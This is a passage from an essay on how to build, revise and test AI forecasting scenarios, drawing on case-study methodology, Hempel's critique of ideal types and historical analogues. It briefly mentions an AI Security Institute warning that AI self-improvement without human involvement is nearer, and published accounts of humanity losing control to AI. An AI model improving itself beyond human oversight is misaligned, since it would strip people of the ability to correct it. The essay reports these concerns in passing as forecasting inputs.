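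The committee and Pielke disagree about when RCP8.5 became implausible. The committee says the world changed, in which case the pathway may have been a reasonable type when researchers chose it. Pielke rejects the explanation that renewables and climate policy made the difference. If he is right, the pathway may have been a poor baseline from the start. A dated record of what its makers expected, and of which observations later contradicted them, would help to settle this.

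A pathway that is too implausible to use as a baseline can still be a good stress test. An engineer estimating the damage a sea wall will probably suffer needs plausible emissions, and using RCP8.5 would exaggerate the damage. But an extreme case like RCP8.5 is useful for testing how much warming the wall can survive, even if nobody ever burns as much coal as the pathway assumes, because lower emissions could also produce severe warming if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

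An AI scenario can still be useful after it stops being plausible. Progress Stalls, in which AI stays at its 2025 level, is no longer a plausible account of the world in 2030, but it could show a British ministry what would happen if the country lost access to the best foreign models. Some of the UK scenarios assume that this access will continue. Unpredictable Advanced AI could also have stayed in the set as a stress test.

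This works only if everyone remembers each type's role. *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026) argues that commentators are already using the highest of the new climate scenarios to bring back RCP8.5. Each type therefore needs a label, such as "baseline" or "stress test", in every summary and chart.

Users can also drop a type before the evidence rules it out. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a certainty and kept only the three with faster progress. This is partly reasonable because even the lowest score now means very capable AI. But AI company valuations fall sharply in 2028 in both scenarios it dropped, and a hospital that depends on a small AI supplier would want to know whether it could cope with such a fall.

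### Keeping a revision record

A revision record lists every change with its old and new values, the reason for it, and the observation that forced it. For the UK set, part of the record would look like this:

| What changed | Old | New | Reason given | Observation that forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the lowest capability score | AI that answers requests | AI that writes nearly all code | AI has advanced greatly since 2023 | METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years |
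| Slow Burn, access | 1 | 2 or 3 | Developers focus on products, and open models are easy to adapt | None given |
| Open Frontier, capability | 3 | 1 | To represent a slowdown | None given |
| Transformation Economy, capability | 4 | 3 | None given | None given |
| Transformation Economy, adoption | 3 | 5 | Widespread job losses require widespread adoption | None given |
| Take-Off, safety | 4 | 1 | To include themes from the merged scenario | None given |

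The last column is mostly empty because Annex C justifies its changes by what each scenario is meant to represent. Such reasons can be good. For instance, a scenario would be inconsistent if AI replaced a large share of workers while few firms used it. But the record should mark these changes as design choices so that nobody mistakes them for lessons from experience.

The makers should also grade the old edition on its own scale before they change anything. This is unusually easy for the 2023 edition because it listed turning points in 2025 for every scenario. "AI Disappoints" began with an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis, whereas spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. In "Wild West", authoritarian states sold cheap, capable AI around the world, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model that had cost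 far less to train than Western ones. Annex C includes no grades for these turning points.

The new scenarios are harder to check because the earliest date in any of them is 2028, but the assumptions behind their economics could provide an earlier test. In Slow Burn, only a small proportion of firms have successfully integrated AI by 2030. In Augmented Growth, around half have adopted it, and in Take-Off most use it. About one in four UK firms used AI in 2026. The team could decide now that Slow Burn has failed on adoption if a named official survey finds more than half of firms using AI by the end of 2028. The team would then have to match the world to another type instead of quietly redefining what a 1 means.

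A candidate for the next entry arrived in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that self-improvement by AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Take-Off depends on such self-improvement, so the letter is a reason to consider that scenario more likely, but not to change any scenario's profile. Because the letter reports a judgment rather than a measurement, the entry should name a result that would confirm the judgment, such as an AI system that designs and trains a better successor without human help, and a date by which the absence of that result would count against it.

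## How far general claims can rest on few or unobserved cases

General claims such as "AI progress slows when investors lose interest" usually rest on many cases, but the world has only one AI trajectory. To generalise, an analyst has to divide that trajectory into smaller cases, draw on cases from other technologies, or reason about trajectories that never happened.

### What counts as a case

The political scientist Gerring defines a case study as the close study of one unit to understand a larger class of similar units. The unit depends on the question. If a ministry asks how capable the world's best AI will be in 2030, the unit is the whole trajectory. If it asks whether AI improves faster at some kinds of work than at others, there are dozens of units, one for each kind of work.

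| Possible cases | How many | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| The world's most advanced AI | 1 | – |
| Abilities, such as language or vision | 9 in the OECD's list | Models, chips and training methods |
| Leading developers | Perhaps ten | Chip suppliers, investors, published research, and staff who change jobs |
| Countries | Almost 200 | Models from the same few companies |
| Periods since the 1950s | A few booms and "AI winters" | Each builds on the one before |

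These cases are far from independent. Hobbs and colleagues note that a few companies hold much of the capital, computing power and talent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a handful of large corporations that control leading AI research, backed by a network of banks, venture funds and government agencies.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the average correlation between cases is ρ, then n cases tell an analyst about as much about the average as

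n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the OECD's nine abilities have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) because the same models produce most of them. They are then worth about 1.2 independent cases. Using 200 countries with the same correlation raises the figure only to 1.25, and adding more countries would barely change it.

Developers also influence one another. Statistical generalisation assumes that what happens to one case doesn't affect the others. Bennett (2022) calls this a very demanding assumption in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, other companies trained their own. If progress then sped up at five companies, this would count as one confirmation rather than five, because the same invention would be behind each case.

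A feature that two cases share is unlikely to explain a difference between them. METR's estimates of the doubling time were 2.9 months for competition mathematics and 20 months for driving. Developers in both fields can buy much the same chips, so chips probably don't explain the gap. But the comparison can't show what a worldwide chip shortage would do, because a shortage would affect both fields at once.

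### Claims that hold within a type

Researchers with few cases can make narrower claims. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett set out one way to do this, typological theory, in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005). *George and Bennett on case study methodology* (2014), a commentary on the book, explains that causes are hard to establish in society because most outcomes come from unforeseen combinations of separate influences. A cause that matters in one combination may have no effect in another.

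A conditional generalisation therefore covers only cases that share a stated combination of conditions. Bennett illustrates this with governments' responses to epidemics. Some isolate only people with symptoms, while others quarantine whole areas. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight types:

| How the disease spreads | Health care | Leaving a quarantined area | Expected response | What governments did |
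|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Strong | Easy | Unclear | Taiwan and Canada used quarantine |
| Air | Strong | Hard | Quarantine | Hong Kong and Singapore used quarantine |
| Air | Weak | Easy | Quarantine | Vietnam used quarantine |
| Air | Weak | Hard | Quarantine | China used quarantine |
| Contact | Strong | Easy | Isolation | The US and EU countries used isolation |
| Contact | Strong | Hard | Isolation | No cases |
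| Contact | Weak | Easy | Unclear | Liberia tried quarantine; Guinea and Sierra Leone did not |
| Contact | Weak | Hard | Unclear | No cases |

One conditional generalisation from this table is that governments use quarantine when a disease spreads through the air and people can't easily leave. The three West African countries are worth studying closely because they responded differently under the same conditions, so the table must be missing a factor that explains the difference.

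Bennett also concludes that quarantine is far more likely for airborne diseases. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because every airborne case in the table is SARS in 2003 and every contact case is Ebola in 2013 to 2015. Any other difference between the two epidemics could explain the pattern. A table of AI developers would have the same weakness if all the fast ones used one training method and all the slow ones used another.

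Knowing how a cause works can partly make up for having few cases. Bennett imagines a voter who unexpectedly supports a candidate because she is his sister-in-law. The explanation is convincing but applies to hardly anyone else. Darwin, by contrast, studied a few species of birds and found a mechanism that should apply to all living things.

A single case can reveal a lot. In 2012, doctors gave an experimental cancer therapy to a girl named Emily Whitehead, who nearly died from a severe immune reaction. Tests showed that one inflammatory substance had reached 1,000 times its normal level, and a drug that blocked it saved her. The doctors learned that the therapy was destroying her cancer and how to treat a side effect that threatened other patients. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic also covered only one case, but METR could examine whether AI's help was causing the company's faster progress,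 which a survey of twenty companies' test scores could not have shown.

### Combinations with no cases

Two of the eight types in the epidemic table have no cases. The sociologist Charles Ragin called this problem "limited diversity" in *The Comparative Method* (1987). Real cases tend to cluster in a few combinations, so any conclusion about the whole table depends on what the researcher assumes about the empty combinations.

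METR's measurements of AI have the same gap. Suppose someone wants to know why AI has improved so slowly at driving. One possible reason is that driving takes place in the physical world. Another is that a computer can't easily mark the result, so a human driver has to decide when to intervene. METR's seven kinds of task fill only two of the four combinations:

| | A computer can mark the result | A person has to judge it |
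|---|---|---|
| **On a computer** | Six kinds of task, with doubling times of 2.5 to 7 months | No cases |
| **In the physical world** | No cases | Driving, with a doubling time of 20 months |

These figures fit either explanation. Whether an analyst attributes the slow progress to the physical world or to the lack of automatic marking depends on how quickly they assume AI would improve at physical tasks that are marked automatically. They have no evidence for that assumption, and measuring more kinds of automatically marked computer task wouldn't provide any.

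A warehouse robot whose work can be checked with scales would help fill one empty cell. OpenAI's records of research tasks may partly fill the other, since much research takes judgment. The length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete has grown about as fast as the length of the software tasks. This suggests that the physical world is the bigger obstacle, though the evidence comes from one company over a short period.

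In later work, Ragin distinguished easy assumptions about empty combinations from difficult ones. Assuming that a result would still occur after adding a condition is easy if the condition favours the result and difficult if it works against it. In the epidemic table, Bennett expects isolation when a disease spreads by contact, health care is strong and people can't leave. That is a difficult assumption, because quarantine becomes more tempting when people can't escape it.

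For whole AI trajectories, nearly every combination of conditions has no observed case. For example, researchers cannot use the past decade to study how AI develops when computing power stops growing but algorithms keep improving, because both have advanced throughout.

### Hempel's objection

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a more basic objection to ideal types in *Typological methods in the natural and the social sciences* (1950s, reprinted in a journal in 2000). He argued that an ideal type can explain events only if it belongs to a theory with general laws that observations could refute.

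This follows from his view of explanation. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, describes deductive explanation as deducing an event from general laws and particular facts. The ideal gas of physics meets this standard. No real gas behaves exactly like it, but a broader theory explains why real gases come close and when they don't. Weber's city economy has no such theory to support it.

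Nor does Progress Slows. Someone who says that AI improved slowly because the world followed Progress Slows has only repeated that it improved slowly.

A rough law shows what Hempel was asking for. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Better algorithms have also halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together, the two make training about 11 times more effective each year. If the software horizon doubles every seven months, each doubling takes roughly a fourfold increase in effective training. Treating that as a law gives these results:

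| What keeps growing | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms | 7 months |
| Computing power only | 12 months |
| Algorithms only | 16 months |
| Neither | The horizon stops growing |

Progress Continues, Progress Slows and Progress Stalls now follow from stated conditions. The law can be tested, and it has apparently failed. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Under the law, effective training would have had to grow almost 300-fold a year, instead of 11-fold. The law omits something, perhaps the gains from training models to reason.

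Defenders of ideal types can reply that Weber never meant them to be explanations. Wagner and Härpfer (2014), in *On the Very Idea of an Ideal Type*, quote his description of the type as a "limiting concept", a standard for comparison. Halas, in *Weber's Ideal Types and Idealization*, likens ideal types to the "point mass" of physics, an object with mass but no size, and argues that they help people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The steady curve, for example, doesn't explain why the horizon in METR's figures doubled every three months rather than every seven, but nobody would have known to ask without comparing the figures with the curve.

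Alfred Schutz's *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences* responded to the 1952 symposium where Hempel spoke. Schutz wrote that scholars had argued for more than half a century over whether social science should copy the methods of natural science.

The defence works for an analyst who uses a type only as a standard of comparison, but not for one who predicts falling wages because the world is "in" Progress Accelerates. That prediction needs something like the economic model of Korinek and colleagues, whose assumptions economists can test separately.

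Scenario planning has no agreed theory that scenario writers can use. In *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) found that for more than a decade, researchers had introduced their papers by complaining that the field had too little theory and too many methods. The researchers then added another theory or typology, which made the confusion worse. Spaniol and Rowland conclude that if the complaint is true, the field needs more evidence to choose among its existing theories. For AI trajectories, checking one proposed law against measurements would probably be more informative than adding another typology.

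### Historical analogues as borrowed cases

Hobbs and colleagues borrow a case from another technology for each of their types:

| Type | Analogue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Speed of passenger aircraft | Rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress Slows | Discovery of antibiotics | Many discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer as existing methods ran out of easy finds |
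| Progress Continues | Moore's law | The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress Accelerates | DNA sequencing | Cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

Each analogue was chosen because its outcome fits the type. The four analogues show that technologies can develop in these ways, but not how often they do. If 95 technologies in 100 slowed down and the other five were divided among the remaining types, a researcher could still have found one example of each.

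Bennett describes a similar mistake in business research. *In Search of Excellence* (1982) studied high-performing companies and claimed to have found the principles behind their success. Within a few years, most of the companies had average or poor returns. Some companies do well for years by chance, and a study that selects only successful companies can't separate chance from good management.

The shape also depends on the years and the measure chosen. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, $8,000 in early 2012 and $500 in 2022. The cost halved about every 20 months at first, then every five months, and then every two and a half years. Depending on the period, DNA sequencing could illustrate Progress Continues, Progress Accelerates or Progress Slows. Aircraft speed stalled, but aircraft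 kept getting more fuel-efficient. The stall in speed had economic as well as physical causes, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 but was too expensive for most travellers.

Analogies can still suggest what to look for. Jedlička uses them this way, without claiming that AI will repeat any one precedent. They become a problem when a decision depends on a single comparison. George and Bennett explain in *How to Do Case Studies* that George developed his method of asking the same questions about every case to discourage decision-makers from relying on one historical analogy. The OECD paper gives officials only one analogy, aircraft, for its Progress Stalls scenario.

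A fairer study would choose its technologies before looking at how they turned out:

1. Take a list of technologies from an old publication, such as a 1990 engineering yearbook. An old list includes technologies that later failed and that people have since forgotten.
2. Keep those that had improved rapidly for the previous ten years, as AI has.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the later data to choose one measure of performance for each.
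4. Define each shape by a numerical rule, such as "each doubling takes at least 20% longer than the last".
5. Apply the rules to the next five years and count the results.

If 6 of 40 technologies stalled, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. The true uncertainty would be larger, because many of the 40 would depend on the same computer chips. People would also disagree about which technologies resemble AI, so the researchers should publish separate results for categories such as software and drugs. But even a rough range would give planners an estimate of how often technologies stall, which they can't get from the four analogues.

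### The society a technology enters

The analogues so far have been about the pace of a technology. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) use one to think about a technology's effects. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, near the end of a world war. Virmajoki and Laakkonen imagine that several countries had instead built such bombs in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression, as extremist movements were gaining power. Frightened governments might have avoided war, or desperate ones might have used the bombs early. The rest of the century would probably have looked very different, even with the same bomb.

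They conclude that analysts should write one set of scenarios for AI and another for society, then place each AI scenario into several social ones. Their example is software that groups research papers by topic and suggests connections between distant fields. It could lead to many collaborations at a university that rewards them, but even the best version would achieve little at one where departments keep to themselves.

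The generalisation "rapid AI progress causes unemployment" omits the labour-market conditions on which the effect depends. A more defensible claim would be "rapid AI progress causes unemployment where employers can easily dismiss staff and workers find it hard to change occupation". The UK set partly allows for such conditions by placing two different societies on each of its two slower trajectories.

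The thought experiment can't show which society would have used the bomb, and Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim it does. They accept that nobody can have direct evidence about events that never happened, and that telling plausible alternatives from far-fetched ones is a problem.

### Testing claims about unobserved cases

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for this problem in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). One is to change as few established facts as possible, and the early atomic bomb does badly on it. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, so a bomb in the early 1930s would require physics to have advanced years sooner and governments to have paid for a vast project during a depression. A much smaller change would be enough. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms without realising it. If they had understood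 their results, the world would have known about fission four years sooner.

The tests also work for possible futures, using the present instead of the historical record. An AI stall, for example, could be described this way: "If investors halve their spending on AI in 2027, the best AI of mid-2030 will be no more capable than the best AI at the end of 2027."

| Test | What it requires | How the claim does |
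|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A definite cause and a definite outcome | Passes, if the claim names a measure of capability |
| Compatible steps | Steps that fit together and fit the starting change | Doubtful, because governments might replace the money |
| Few changes to known facts | A start close to the real world | Passes, because it starts from AI as it is |
| Agreement with theory | Steps that fit well-supported theories | Doubtful, because algorithms could keep improving |
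| Agreement with statistics | Steps that fit known frequencies | Unknown, because nobody has a fair sample |
| Further predictions | Consequences that people can check elsewhere | Passes, because developers that lose funding should stop improving |

The original Progress Stalls would fail the first test because Hobbs and colleagues give it several alternative causes. It would now also fail the third because AI has advanced well beyond its 2025 level.

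The fourth test weakens the new version the most. Suppose lower spending stops the growth in computing power but algorithms keep improving at their past rate. Under the rough law above, the horizon would double every 16 months. It would grow three- to fourfold in the 30 months from the end of 2027 to mid-2030, which is a slowdown rather than a stall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that researchers may need more computing power to find better algorithms, in which case the result would be closer to a stall. The remaining claim is that a collapse in investment would slow AI progress sharply, but would stop it only if better algorithms depend heavily on computing power. Researchers could study that dependence now by comparing how many useful ideas come from teams with large and small computing budgets.

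### Risks that remain

A typology can pass all these tests and still mislead people who forget that its types are only concepts. Ludwig von Mises, in *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, reports Weber's warnings against taking concepts for the essence of history, forcing history to fit them, and treating them as real forces. An early sign of this mistake is a sentence that treats a type as a cause, such as "Progress Slows will drive investors away", when the actual cause would be weaker results or higher costs. Rewriting the sentence without the type's name usually exposes the problem, because the writer must then either name a real cause or drop the claim.

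People may also take the set as complete. Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios and variants don't cover every plausible future, but readers of a chart with four curves can easily get the impression that one of them must be right. In all four types, AI in 2030 is at least as capable as in 2025, although a war that destroyed chip factories could leave people with less capable AI than before. Jedlička argues that social conflict could make trajectories branch or reverse. One sign that people are treating the set as complete is that the probabilities add up to 100% with nothing left for "none of these". The makers can add that category and ask people who didn't build the set to write a future that belongs in it.

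Another danger is that a type can be flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. In the OECD paper, Progress Slows could result from falling investment or coincide with high investment. Progress Continues could come with wide adoption, or with slower adoption and declining public acceptance. An analyst could therefore fit almost any news about investment or adoption to either type after the event. An explanation is suspect if it would have worked just as well had the opposite happened.

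The remedy is to decide beforehand how likely each observation would be under each type. Bennett describes case-study research as Bayesian, meaning that researchers start with degrees of belief and adjust them as evidence comes in:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under type A ÷ chance under type B)

Suppose an analyst thinks a stall and steady progress are equally likely. If a fall in investment has a 60% chance under a stall and 50% under steady progress, a fall raises the probability of a stall only from 50% to 55%. If a year with a flat time horizon has an 80% chance under a stall and 5% under steady progress, such a year raises it to 94%. These percentages are invented, but writing down real estimates in advance would show which news deserves attention.

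Finally, scenarios can change the behaviour they describe. Jedlička recalls Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Investors who read a convincing account of an AI stall might likewise withdraw funding and cause one. A scenario can also prevent the outcome it describes. A frightening account of a take-off might lead governments to restrict AI, though it might instead lead them to race for it. Jedlička criticises two well-known accounts of humanity gradually losing control to AI for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

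Scenarios are sometimes meant to change behaviour. In the last years of apartheid, political and economic leaders in South Africa took part in scenario workshops at Mont Fleur. Spaniol and Rowland report that the resulting scenarios recurred in the country's media for years, and that many people in the field celebrate them as part of the peaceful transition to democracy. In one scenario, "Ostrich", the government refused to face reality and avoided a negotiated settlement. A settlement was in fact reached, but that does not make the scenario a failure, because it may have worked as a warning. Nor can we assume that it did, since many other pressures also favoured a settlement.

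This risk is greatest when the people in a scenario also read it, as ministers and AI executives often do. The writers can reduce it by including readers' likely reaction in the scenario and recording at the start what they expect to happen if people act on the warning and if they ignore it. Someone who checks the scenario later can then compare events with the expectation that applies.

### Which claims have the most support

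These claims run from the best supported to the worst:

| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI could stop improving before 2030 | A way it could happen that contradicts nothing we know |
| Conditional | If computing power stops growing, AI will improve more slowly | A known mechanism, and cases that differ in the condition |
| Robustness across types | The tax authority's pilot pays off under all four OECD types | A sound conditional claim for every type, and a set with no important gaps |
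| Frequency | About 15% of technologies like AI stall | A fair sample of comparable cases |

Claims that something is possible are the easiest to support, and the aircraft example helps support a claim of this kind. They are also weak, because so many things are possible. Their main use is to keep planners from ignoring a future altogether.

Conditional claims are more informative, and a few about AI have some evidence behind them. The comparison between mathematics and driving provides limited evidence, but it cannot establish the cause because some combinations of conditions have no observed cases. Claims about whole trajectories depend much more on reasoning about mechanisms, because there are no other trajectories to compare.

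The argument for a robust policy is more fragile than the argument for a conditional claim, even though the policy may feel safer. The pilot's gain of at least €20 million depends on four estimates, one for each type, and all four have to be right. The gain could also disappear in a future that the set leaves out. The authority might still choose the pilot, since it has to choose something, but it should check most carefully the estimate for the type where an error would cost most.

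Nobody can yet support a claim about how often AI trajectories stall or take off. The 14% chance that economists give rapid progress is a degree of belief rather than a frequency counted from past trajectories. The fairer study of technologies could give them a better starting point, but more AI forecasts would not. Even after 2030, there will be only one completed trajectory to check those forecasts against.
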